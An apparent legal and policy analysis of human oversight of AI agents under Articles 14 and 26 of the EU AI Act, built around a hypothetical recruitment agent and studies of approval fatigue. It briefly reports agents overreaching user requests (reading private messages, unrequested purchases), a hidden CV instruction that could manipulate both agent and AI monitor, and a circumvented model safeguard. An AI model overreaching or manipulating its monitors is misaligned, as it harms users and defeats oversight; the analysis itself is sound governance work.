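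Approval gates can miss harm that builds up slowly. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. It handles dozens of items an hour, and the meetings it declines gradually cut a student off from supervision. No single refusal would have seemed important enough to need human approval. The recruitment agent might similarly offer only early-morning interviews because managers are free then, and lose applicants who take children to school.

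Baum and colleagues propose that, before the agent starts, a person set an agenda of rules, constraints and values, along with the conditions under which the agent must hand a matter to a person. Afterwards the person reviews what the agent did and revises the agenda for the next run. They present this as an addition to live intervention, which takes place when those conditions are met. The retailer's agenda could require the agent to offer a choice of interview times, and to pause if rejections at one store doubled within a week.

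Baum and colleagues argue that this approach is compatible with Article 14(4) and match the approach's requirements to points (a), (c), (d) and (e). They match nothing to point (b), on automation bias, which is a notable gap because someone who has read twenty clean inspection reports may skim the next one. They do acknowledge that inspection can turn into "oversight theatre". Their analysis of responsibility covers only a single person who supervises agents, so it would need more work to cover a company such as the retailer.

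Limits and later inspection could not meet Article 14 by themselves. The article requires effective oversight while the system is in use. A review between runs falls within that period, but it cannot reverse what has already happened. If the retailer inspected the agent's work once a week, about 440 rejections could go out before anyone noticed a faulty rule. The agenda would have to list rejections as a reason to involve a person, which in practice means an approval gate.

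Article 14 therefore seems to require that overseers have limits the agent cannot override, a way to find and correct individual cases, and the chance to stop a serious action before it becomes irreversible. Having a person approve rejections in advance is the obvious way to provide that chance, but Article 14 would probably allow another method if the vendor could show that it worked as well.

### What does the Spanish regulator recommend?

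AESIA's guide, last revised on 10 December 2025, goes further than the wording of Article 14. It distinguishes a person "in the loop", who intervenes in every action before it takes effect, from a person "on the loop", who reviews actions afterwards and can reverse them. For high-risk systems, the guide usually recommends having a person in the loop, even at high volumes. It does not particularly recommend having a person on the loop, because the effects on people's fundamental rights may be hard to reverse. Whichever level the deployer chooses, the system should log the action it proposed or took and the one the responsible person finally took.

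In the guide's examples, an official validates the amount of public aid that software calculates for each family, and a doctor validates each dose that an insulin pump proposes. In both cases "action" means a result that affects someone. The guide does not discuss systems that take many small steps through software tools. For the recruitment agent, AESIA's advice would most sensibly apply to each rejection rather than each calendar lookup.

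On that reading, the retailer would need the full 158 hours of review a month. AESIA concedes that intervening in every action is often impossible when there are many, so it is unclear what the agency would tell a deployer that could not spare the staff. The retailer could have the agent only shortlist candidates and leave rejections to recruiters, but the recruiters would still have the same volume to review.

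The guide is not binding. AESIA wrote it before the Digital Omnibus became law and plans to update it. Other authorities may be less strict, but a vendor that wants to sell in Spain would be wise to offer a setting in which a recruiter approves every rejection.

### What if nobody can read or stop the agent in time?

Gardhouse and colleagues believe that Article 14(4) naively assumes that overseers can understand an agent's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse its actions. Agents may work faster than any person can follow, and several may interact. Automatic emergency switches work only if someone has anticipated the triggering event, and a rollback needs a safe state to return to, which may not exist after an irreversible action. The vendor may also get too little information from the model's supplier to explain the agent's behaviour.

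These technical problems are real, but Article 14 can be read as a condition for putting a high-risk system on the market. On that reading, an agent that nobody can oversee could not legally be sold for high-risk uses. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. Baum and colleagues would likewise defer high-risk deployments until effective oversight is possible, and they doubt that today's agents meet their conditions.

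The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" is a weak basis for avoiding this result, even if a provider argues that an impossible form of oversight cannot be appropriate. The phrase qualifies the five abilities, but not the duty in Article 14(1) to make effective oversight possible. Article 14(3) mentions technical feasibility only for measures built into the system, and a provider that cannot build them in must still specify measures for the deployer. Article 14(3) also requires more oversight for more autonomous systems, so a provider cannot use its agent's independence as a reason to offer less.

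Speed is often a design choice too. The recruitment agent could reject 1,900 people in a few minutes, but no applicant benefits from that speed, and the vendor can make the agent wait. The objection is stronger where delay is dangerous, for example when an agent has to balance a power grid within seconds. A person could still set limits for such an agent and take it out of service, but could not meaningfully approve its individual actions.

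Gardhouse and colleagues also point out that oversight is expensive and can undermine the reason for buying an agent. This is probably the more practical worry. A retailer that must review every rejection may decide the agent saves too little time to be worth its price, or may buy it and review the rejections badly.

### Can software do the overseeing?

Since a person cannot watch thousands of steps, vendors will want other software to do it. Article 14 does not prohibit this as long as the software supports human overseers. Recital 73 calls for mechanisms that help overseers decide "if, when and how to intervene", and an automatic alert about an unusual number of rejections is one such mechanism.

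Article 14(1) requires that "natural persons" be able to oversee the system, so software cannot replace people entirely. If the vendor used a second AI model to approve rejections at the gate, the retailer would have no human overseer. A monitor that chooses which cases a person sees is probably acceptable if people set its thresholds, check samples of what it lets through and can change it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* similarly argues that human oversight means little unless the software that decides when to involve a person is well calibrated.

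Wehrung adds that a monitor nobody can inspect only moves the opacity from the agent to the monitor. If both run on similar models, a hidden instruction in a CV might manipulate both. A simple rule, such as blocking any email to an address not on the application, is not vulnerable to such instructions.

The second version of the vending-machine experiment described earlier is a small warning, because it included another AI agent as "CEO" and still lost money at the *Wall Street Journal*.

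## Can people oversee an agent effectively?

Article 14 assumes that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively if its provider designs it well. Most research on that assumption concerns software that advises a person, who then decides. In 2026, several studies measured how people supervise agents that act. They suggest that people are poor at approving a long series of small steps. People do better with fewer decisions and good evidence, but still miss a lot.

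Doubts about human oversight are older than the Act. While the Act was still a proposal, The Parliament Magazine published a call for mandatory tests of oversight, which the final Article 14 does not prescribe. The piece began with the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was hit by a self-driving car in the United States in 2018. The car had been in autonomous mode for just under 20 minutes and alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision. By then the operator had become complacent and stopped supervising it.

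### When software advises and a person decides

The experiment closest to the recruitment example comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game that measured trustworthiness, and the professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well. About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans, and the rest from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality.

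The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, although the researchers had told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They slightly favoured women when they worked without AI but disadvantaged women when they used the generic AI. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias.

Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Some professionals overrode the fair AI in favour of applicants they preferred anyway. A recruiter at the retailer who often overrules the agent may likewise not be correcting its mistakes, so the number of overrides is a poor measure of oversight.

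The experiment's task, adding up numbers, is not much like working in a shop, and 12 choices are too few to show the effects of fatigue. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports a University of Washington experiment in which people were more compliant. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview, first without advice and then with simulated AI recommendations, some of which were biased. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, but participants' choices mirrored the bias in the recommendations.

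Estimates of automation bias vary a lot between settings. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of medical staff reading pathology images, found it in about 7% of cases, although the AI improved performance overall. Time pressure did not make it more frequent, though it may have made the errors worse. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence was much weaker when experts did a task from their own job, and many of the other participants were online workers with little reason to check anything.

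The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. If the vendor's screen lets a recruiter confirm a rejection with one click but requires a written reason to stop it, the design encourages over-reliance.

The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) analyses the assumptions behind human oversight but contains no measurements of its own. The law firm Fox Rothschild (2025) lists the 12 myths the paper identifies. One is that automated systems reliably hand over to a person in unusual situations, although most cannot judge their own limits accurately. This is a problem for any agent that decides when to ask for help.

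### When software acts and a person supervises

The largest experiment on agents also had the most discouraging result. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent in a test environment, and the researchers replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

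Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about the consequences. Still, a fall from 17% to 5% is hard to explain without fatigue or habit. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, but this is weaker evidence because most of the requests are probably harmless.

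Reviewers did better in a smaller study that varied what they could see. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Volunteers who saw only a short description approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Those who saw the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps approved 32.5%. Those whose screen also connected those steps to the proposed action approved 24.2%, but the difference between the last two groups is uncertain.

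Half the requests in that study were unsafe, which gave participants a reason to stay suspicious. The Anthropic experiment had one dangerous command among many routine ones, which is closer to what a recruiter would face. This difference may explain part of the gap between the two results, although the tasks and participants also differed.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40% of the overreaching ones. They spent 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. Some of the overreach was mild, and the overreaching action they allowed most often was a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding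 that call, they allowed about 32%, including reading private messages and buying things nobody had requested.

A second group in the same study set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision, and they usually agreed when the assistant asked. Yan added participants to this group after the initial random assignment, so the comparison is not fully randomized.

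This result is a reason for caution about Baum and colleagues' proposal that people set an agent's rules before it starts. A recruiter writing rules for one familiar process would probably do better than a member of the public working with four broad categories. But the retailer could not assume that its rules were protective just because a person wrote them.

Everyday use is harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions, mostly from late 2025 and early 2026. New users of the coding agent let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when needed.

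That reading is plausible, but the data do not show whether users interrupted at the right moments. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures also come from one company's product, and Anthropic's own model classified the reasons for the interruptions.

Interviews give some idea of why people stop checking. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Participants understood an agent mainly through what they could see and review, and were less sure what it did behind the scenes. The researchers warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak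 user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval request did not make its effect clear; some reports involved both problems. Because the study covers only cases where damage occurred, it cannot show how often review prevented damage.

Software that helps people watch an agent may not be enough to make oversight effective. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a report for the UK AI Security Institute, finds that recent models are becoming harder to monitor.

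### How far does the research on advice carry over?

A recruiter who must confirm an agent's rejections before they go out is in much the same position as the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, because the agent recommends and the recruiter decides. The experiment's findings on bias and on reluctance to make extra effort should therefore apply fairly directly to this kind of approval step.

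These studies of advice apply less well to the agent's other steps, and probably overstate how well people can oversee them. The professionals saw everything the AI had used, and they compared two applicants at a time. Someone supervising an agent may see only the last of several steps, after an earlier one has had an effect. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a workshop of 30 experts. They argue that an overseer needs the power to intervene, enough information, the authority to act and a procedure to follow, and that agents make each of these harder to provide. For instance, another company may hold the logs that would explain what the agent did.

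The studies of agents have the opposite weakness as evidence about recruiters. Coding testers had to judge technical commands in somebody else's project, whereas a recruiter knows what a suitable applicant looks like, so we can't assume that recruiters would catch only 13.6% of bad rejections. But recruiters may also get worse with volume, as the testers did after 50 requests, and a recruiter reviewing 1,900 rejections a month would pass 50 on most working days.

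### The burden of approving every action

If half of the 12 steps per application assumed earlier need a recruiter's approval, the retailer's 2,000 applications require 12,000 approvals a month. At 30 seconds each, these take 100 hours. Hossain and colleagues measured median times from 16 seconds for the barest request to 39 seconds for the full log, so 30 seconds is a reasonable assumption for a request that contains some evidence.

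Suppose also that 1% of the actions are wrong, or 120 a month. If reviewers catch 80% of these errors, 24 get through, but if they are tired and catch 40%, 72 do. Reviewers could instead check only the 1,900 rejections and spend three minutes on each. The table assumes that errors are spread evenly across all actions, so 19 of the 120 are wrong rejections.

| What recruiters review | Share of errors caught | Hours a month | Wrong rejections sent | Other errors that pass |
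|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action, 30 seconds each | 80% | 100 | 4 | 20 |
| Every action, 30 seconds each, tired | 40% | 100 | 11 | 61 |
| Rejections only, 3 minutes each | 80% | 95 | 4 | 101 |

Reviewing only rejections lets more errors through, 105 in total, but the errors are not equally serious. A double-booked interview is a nuisance that a store manager can fix, while a wrongly rejected applicant may never find out. The longer review would also catch some of the other errors. For example, a misread certificate matters mainly because it leads to a rejection, and a recruiter with three minutes to review that rejection can open the application and see the mistake.

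The comparison depends on whether more time and fewer items keep reviewers alert. If reviewers caught only 40% of wrong rejections even at three minutes per rejection, 11 wrong rejections would still go out, and the retailer would have gained nothing by leaving the other actions unreviewed. Reviewing rejections also doesn't stop the agent from sending personal data to the wrong person, which the retailer has to prevent by limiting the agent's permissions.

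The 80% figure is generous, because it is higher than the average for human reviewers in any of the three experiments on agents. Of the 120 errors, 29 would get through at the detection rate Hossain and colleagues found with their best screen, and 66 at the rate they found with the most basic one. About 104 would get through at the rate in Anthropic's experiment, so the retailer would pay for 100 hours of work that stopped about 16 errors.

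Asking for more approvals can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose attention declines with each request. In the model, safety is highest when the software sends the reviewer only some of the actions, because trivial ones use up attention needed for dangerous ones. This is a simulation, not a study of real reviewers, so it doesn't show how many approvals would be best for a recruiter. Its results are consistent with the decline that Anthropic measured.

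### Can oversight be made to work?

There is a good case that these failures come from bad arrangements rather than human inability. People approve almost everything when an agent interrupts them hundreds of times with requests they can barely interpret, but they are more critical when a question is worth asking. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its coding agent presents, compared with 3% of single permission requests. Some of those rejections are surely matters of taste, but the rejections still show that people read the plans.

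Developers can design an agent to ask its overseer better questions. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) distinguishes a checkpoint, where the agent always stops, from escalation, where it stops only if it judges that it should. The paper also suggests that agents write drafts or pending records, which a person can change before they become final. The recruitment agent could put its rejections on a pending list, with the job's requirements beside the parts of the application that led to each result. A fixed checkpoint suits rejections better than escalation, because escalation depends on the agent's own judgment and the EDPS doubts that systems can recognise their own limits.

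Fixed checkpoints take little staff time if few actions are irreversible. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled from its customers were irreversible. In the recruitment example, however, rejections make up about 16% of the agent's actions, so the retailer would still need 95 hours a month for the checkpoints. That is a lot of time, but it may be less than the retailer would need to read 2,000 applications without the agent.

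Reviewers also need the authority to say no. According to Fox Rothschild's summary, the EDPS wants them to be able to act independently "without fear of repercussions". This matters because the professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. A recruiter with a target of 60 approvals an hour has no authority in practice to spend ten minutes on a doubtful case. The EDPS (2026) adds in a later checklist that high-risk processing needs more formal and robust oversight, while low-risk processing may justify a lighter check.

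The evidence for training is weaker. Warning the professionals about the discriminatory AI did not make them less likely to follow it, so a slide about automation bias will probably achieve little. The professionals asked for guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The retailer could provide both by having its recruiters practise on past applications with known outcomes. By planting errors of the kind AESIA recommends, it could also measure how many its recruiters catch. It would need a fair number of planted errors to get a precise estimate. If recruiters caught 12 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

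Even the best-informed volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests and refused 14% of the legitimate ones. When the danger depended on a link across several steps, the organised screen helped no more than the plain log, with seven unsafe approvals out of 30 in each group. These numbers are small, but such links are typical of agents.

Choosing which cases people see also has drawbacks. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians with an AI that withheld some of its advice. Withholding advice reduced the harm from bad advice overall, but the clinicians missed more cases that needed attention. A recruiter might likewise check an application less carefully if the agent had not marked it as doubtful.

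Recruiters who review rejections one by one can also miss a gradual pattern, such as slightly lower scores for women. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's summary of its own experiment, concludes that individual oversight is not enough and calls for continuous monitoring of outcomes. To do this, the retailer would have to compare rejection rates between groups, where it can lawfully collect the data, and include cases where recruiters overruled the agent.

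When the vendor judges the residual risk under Article 9, it should therefore treat human review as a safeguard with a failure rate. If the agent proposes 19 wrong rejections a month and tests show that recruiters catch 60% of them, about eight still go through. The vendor has to decide whether that number is acceptable, and cannot assume it is zero because a person approved each rejection.

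## What must an organisation that uses an agent do under Article 26?

The recruiters who check the agent's work are employed by the retailer, and only the retailer can train them and give them enough time. Article 26 therefore places most duties of day-to-day use on the deployer, in this case the retailer. Many of these duties are only a sentence long, and, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, lawmakers wrote the Act before agents were in wide use. The Commission's plans for 2026 include guidelines on what deployers of high-risk systems must do (*Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*).

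### Who is the deployer?

A deployer uses an AI system "under its authority". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain this as taking responsibility for the decision to deploy the system and for how it is used, including its outputs. The deployer doesn't need technical control of the system. These guidelines are non-binding and concern Article 50, but the definition they interpret applies to the whole Act.

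On this reading, the retailer is the deployer even if the agent runs on the vendor's servers, and even if employees or freelancers operate it on the retailer's behalf and under its control.

It is less clear who the deployer is when an employee uses an agent without being asked to. Suppose a recruiter privately signs up for a recruitment agent and has it rank 40 applicants without telling anyone. The recruiter is not acting on the retailer's instructions, and the exception for personal use does not apply because this is work. The recruiter could therefore be the deployer, although a single employee would then have to assign overseers and keep logs for the retailer's hiring decisions.

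The retailer is the more natural deployer if it knew about and tolerated the practice, or used the rankings knowing where they came from. If it had banned such tools and had no reason to suspect anything, it is hard to say it decided to deploy one. It would still be responsible for its hiring decisions under equality law. Article 26 might not apply if the recruiter had used a general assistant that was not high-risk, although using it for recruitment could make someone its provider.

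The case is easier when the store manager uses the retailer's own agent to rank staff for dismissal. The retailer decided to deploy that agent, so it remains the deployer and has to show what it did to prevent such use.

It can also be unclear who the deployer is when a company hires a service firm. In an example from the European Commission, a company that commissions an advertisement from an agency and has no say in whether or how the agency uses AI is not a deployer. Likewise, if the retailer asks a recruitment agency for five good candidates and leaves the method to the agency, the agency is the deployer. But the retailer is the deployer if it chooses the AI agent, sets the criteria and pays a firm to operate it.

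Many arrangements will fall between these two. The agency might choose the agent while the retailer sets the score below which applicants are rejected, so each controls part of the use. The Act has no rule on joint deployers like the one on joint controllers in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), so the two companies would be wise to divide the work by contract. The Commission's reading also gives clients a reason not to ask how an agency works, because a client that gives no instructions about AI is less likely to be a deployer.

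### Following the instructions for use

Article 26(1), in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, requires the deployer to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to ensure that it uses the system according to the system's instructions. Sending every manager the manual is unlikely to be enough, so the retailer might also limit who can log in and which documents they can upload.

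Agents make this duty harder to meet because people can change an agent's behaviour by typing a sentence. A manager might have needed an administrator to add new criteria to older ranking software, but may only have to tell an agent to "prefer people who live nearby", which could exclude applicants from poorer districts. The retailer can reduce this risk by letting only a few trained people edit the agent's standing instructions and by recording each change.

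### Must the deployer carry out the provider's oversight measures?

The vendor's instructions might tell the retailer to have a recruiter open each application before confirming a rejection. Gardhouse and colleagues find only one explicit oversight duty in Article 26, which is to assign oversight to competent people. They read the monitoring duty as passive observation, followed by suspension if a risk arises. They argue that the general duty to follow the instructions "does not clearly extend to establishing complex oversight mechanisms". They go further and conclude that deployers are not required to implement the provider's measures in practice.

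The stronger version is hard to reconcile with the text. Article 13(3)(d) requires the instructions for use to describe the human oversight measures under Article 14, and Article 26(1) requires deployers to follow those instructions, with no exception for the part on oversight.

Article 26(3) also suggests that deployers must implement the oversight measures the provider indicates. It preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". A freedom to decide how to implement the measures makes little sense if the deployer may ignore them. Article 27(1)(e) also requires certain deployers to describe how they implement oversight measures "according to the instructions for use".

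No provision states the duty directly, so a company facing a fine could reasonably argue that such an important obligation should not depend on reading several articles together. The duty also lets a private vendor set legal obligations for its customers, and a vendor worried about blame might demand three reviewers for every rejection. The retailer's best answer would be that Article 14(3) covers only measures appropriate for a deployer to implement.

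The better view is that a deployer must carry out the oversight measures that the instructions clearly describe, although it can choose who does the work and when. If it cannot spare the staff for the review, it must stop using the agent for rejections.

Gardhouse and colleagues have a better point about complex mechanisms. In the instructions, the vendor might tell the retailer to "establish suitable monitoring of the agent's interactions with other systems", without supplying any software for it or saying what is suitable. A small company could comply with that instruction in many ways, some of them nearly worthless. Vendors of agents may be especially tempted to write such instructions, because monitoring an agent often takes software as well as people.

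### Choosing the overseers

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Baum and colleagues distinguish between an overseer who carries out the role and one who holds it only on paper. A recruiter who has an hour a day to oversee 1,900 rejections a month is close to being an overseer only on paper.

An organisation has to assign authority over an agent to a particular person. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law deals with halting machines and AI systems, describes an escalator accident near Boston in February 2026. A man fell and became caught in the steps. People passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. Anyone there could have stopped the escalator, but nobody was responsible for doing so until a transit employee arrived.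 If, say, 30 recruiters and store managers can all pause the agent, the retailer should still name the person who has to decide whether to pause it.

Overseers also need the right tasks. Baum and colleagues use a list by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided a supervisor's work into planning the task, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. Monitoring is the hardest to do well for long, because people's attention drifts and they get used to anomalies. Training recruiters only on the approval screen would prepare them just for monitoring, the task people do least reliably. Recruiters also need to know how the agent's criteria work and have time to examine past decisions.

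An agent can also run outside its overseers' working hours. If the recruiters work 40 hours a week, an agent that runs continuously is unattended for the other 128. Article 26(2) does not mention working hours. The retailer could let the agent read and rank applications overnight and have it send rejections only when a recruiter is on duty.

### Who controls data the agent finds for itself?

Under Article 26(4), a deployer that controls the input data must, to the extent of that control, ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. Article 3(33) defines input data as data "provided to or directly acquired by" the system. Material that an agent finds by itself is therefore input data, but it is less clear whether the deployer controls it.

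The retailer controls which form applicants fill in and which background-check company it connects to the agent, but not what applicants write in their CVs. If the agent can search the web, nobody at the retailer chooses the pages it reads, so Article 26(4) arguably does not apply to those pages.

Control over sources seems a more sensible test than control over each item. If the retailer can switch off web search or restrict it to certain sites, it has some control over the resulting data and should exercise that control. If the retailer cannot change the vendor's search tool, the vendor has to deal with the problem through its own risk management.

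Suppose web search is on and the agent finds information online about 60% of the 2,000 monthly applicants (an assumed share). It then judges 1,200 people partly on what it found and 800 on their applications alone. Old photographs and posts may have nothing to do with the job, and people with no online presence may differ in age or background from the rest. It is therefore doubtful that the data is relevant or representative, and the retailer's safest course is probably to switch the search off.

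Gardhouse and colleagues observe that Article 26(4) appears to require a static check, although they accept that it leaves some room for a more dynamic reading. A single check would be enough for a fixed application form, but an agent that keeps choosing new sources needs either repeated checks or a list of permitted sources.

### Monitoring beyond the instructions

The first sentence of Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use" and, where relevant, to inform the provider. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the duty therefore depends on what the provider wrote. If the vendor's instructions cover only error messages and the number of rejections, the retailer can follow them in full without ever reading the agent's emails.

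Suppose the agent begins to ask applicants whether they plan to have children, and one of them complains. The instructions do not mention this behaviour, and the organisation could not have detected it from the error messages or the number of rejections.

From that moment, the retailer's duty applies even if the instructions don't mention the behaviour. The second sentence of Article 26(5) applies when a deployer has "reason to consider" that using the system as instructed may present a risk under Article 79(1), which covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The reason can come from any source, including a complaint. The retailer must then inform the vendor or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use of the agent.

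Article 26 requires a deployer to react to unexpected behaviour but does not clearly require it to search for it. A retailer that ignored complaints would still have a weak defence, because "reason to consider" seems to depend on the information the retailer had, not on whether anyone read it. The vendor can partly address the lack of a clear duty to search by adding an open-ended check to its instructions for use, such as reading 20 of the agent's emails each week.

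The second sentence covers only use "in accordance with the instructions", so its wording does not require the retailer to suspend the agent if the store manager uses it to rank staff for dismissal. Article 26(1) still requires the retailer to end the misuse, and it would be sensible to tell the vendor as well.

### What counts as a serious incident?

A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authorities. If it cannot reach the provider, the provider's reporting rules in Article 73 apply to the deployer with the necessary changes.

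Article 3(49) defines a serious incident to include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The definition also covers any infringement, serious or not, of EU obligations "intended to protect fundamental rights". On a literal reading, one discriminatory rejection could qualify, and so could an email that unlawfully sends an applicant's health details to a stranger.

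Lawmakers probably didn't want an urgent report about every such email, but the wording gives deployers no obvious threshold for reporting. The Commission planned guidance on serious incidents for 2026, though its plan describes this as guidance for providers.

Incidents involving an agent can be difficult to trace. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that harm may result from the combination of a model, external tools and the way a company has set them up, and that different companies hold the relevant information. Article 3(49) helps a little because it covers incidents that lead to harm "directly or indirectly", so the retailer need not prove which component failed before it reports that the agent sent the email.

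### What does suspension mean in the middle of a task?

Article 26(5) requires the deployer to suspend use of the system, but does not specify how to handle work in progress. Under Article 14, the provider should have built a safe way to halt the agent, but the deployer still has to decide when to use it and what to do with unfinished work.

Perez argues that stopping an agent may not stop everything it started, because control over an agentic system is spread among many parties. The recruitment agent might already have asked the background-check company's agent to contact, say, 15 former employers. Switching off the recruitment agent would not recall those requests, so someone at the retailer would have to phone the background-check company.

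Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the EU, the United States and elsewhere, and found binding requirements on stopping an AI system in only seven. None fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. The retailer should at least save the agent's logs, memory and settings before anyone resets it, since they may be the only evidence of what went wrong.

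The retailer probably could not suspend only the rejections and keep booking interviews. Article 26(5) refers to "the use of that system", which suggests the whole agent. A narrower suspension might be defensible if the remaining function did not depend on the faulty one, but here interview booking does depend on it, because the agent books interviews with the people it ranks highest.

If the retailer fully suspended the agent, its staff would have to read about 920 applications in two weeks, which would take about 77 hours at five minutes each. A retailer with no plan for this work will be tempted to decide that it has no "reason to consider" the agent risky.

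Article 26(5) also sets no rule for when the retailer may switch the agent back on. Perez describes how Anthropic withdrew two models because of a US government order, trained a classifier to block the demonstrated way around their safeguards, and then restored access in stages in June and July 2026. The retailer could likewise wait until the vendor has found and fixed the cause, then restart the agent at one store first.

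### Which logs must the deployer keep?

Under Article 26(6), the deployer must keep those of the system's automatic logs that it controls. It must keep them for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Other laws, especially data protection law, can change the period. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) presents this duty alongside Article 19(1), which gives the provider the same duty for the logs it controls.

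With a program installed on the deployer's own computers, the division is simple. The records of an agent may be in five places:

| Record | Who probably holds it | Duty to keep it under Article 19 or 26 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's steps and scores | The vendor | The vendor |
| Logs the retailer has exported | The retailer | The retailer |
| Emails and calendar changes in the retailer's own systems | The retailer | Doubtful, because the agent may not have generated these records |
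| Requests to the underlying model and its replies | The model's supplier | None for the supplier |
| Messages as the background-check company recorded them | That company | None for that company |

The Act does not define control. If the retailer can download the agent's logs at any time but never does, the logs are arguably still under its control, because it decides whether to have a copy. If it has to ask the vendor for each extract, they probably are not. The retailer should settle this in the contract and ask for access that continues after its subscription ends.

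In the last two rows, the supplier of the model or tool is neither the provider nor the deployer of the recruitment agent, so neither article requires it to keep any logs. Article 25(4) requires the vendor to have a written agreement with its suppliers, and the vendor can ask for logs in that agreement. If the retailer connected a service itself, it would have to negotiate its own terms with the supplier.

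*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can meet the letter of the logging duty and still fail to support human oversight, because nobody can interpret it or connect its entries to the decision in question. *Agentic process evidence* quotes a more practical standard from OWASP, a software security organisation, which calls for audit logs that record who approved an important action and when, along with the action's details and outcome.

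Detailed logs also create privacy risks. At the 12 steps per application assumed earlier, six months of use would produce 144,000 entries, many containing personal data. Jenkins and colleagues call this a paradox because the records that make an agent accountable can also become a form of surveillance. They suggest limiting access by role and setting different retention periods for routine data and evidence that regulators may need. The retailer might keep scores, approvals and reasons longer than the full text of each CV.

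### Telling workers and applicants

Article 26(7) requires an employer, before using a high-risk system at the workplace, to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers that they "will be subject to" its use. The affected workers clearly include employees who apply for another post through the agent.

The retailer should also treat the recruiters as affected if it judges them by how fast they work or how often they disagree with the agent. Their case is less obvious because they operate the agent, but a log of their approvals shows both of these things for each recruiter. The Act lets member states keep or introduce rules that protect workers better, so national law may require the retailer to consult workers as well as inform them.

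Article 26(11) requires an organisation to tell people when a system listed in Annex III makes, or helps to make, decisions about them. The retailer must therefore tell all 2,000 monthly applicants that it uses the agent in this way. A clear notice on the application form would probably be enough, and applicants would see it before deciding whether to apply.

Agents may also affect people who never dealt with the retailer. Discussing the separate transparency duties in Article 50, Bristows points out that it is hard to identify and notify everyone an agent with many tools can reach. The firm recommends keeping an inventory of affected people and attaching a notice to each message the agent sends. For instance, Article 26(11) probably doesn't cover a former employer who receives a reference request from the agent, since the agent isn't making a decision about them, but a line in the email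 would still tell them they are dealing with an AI agent.

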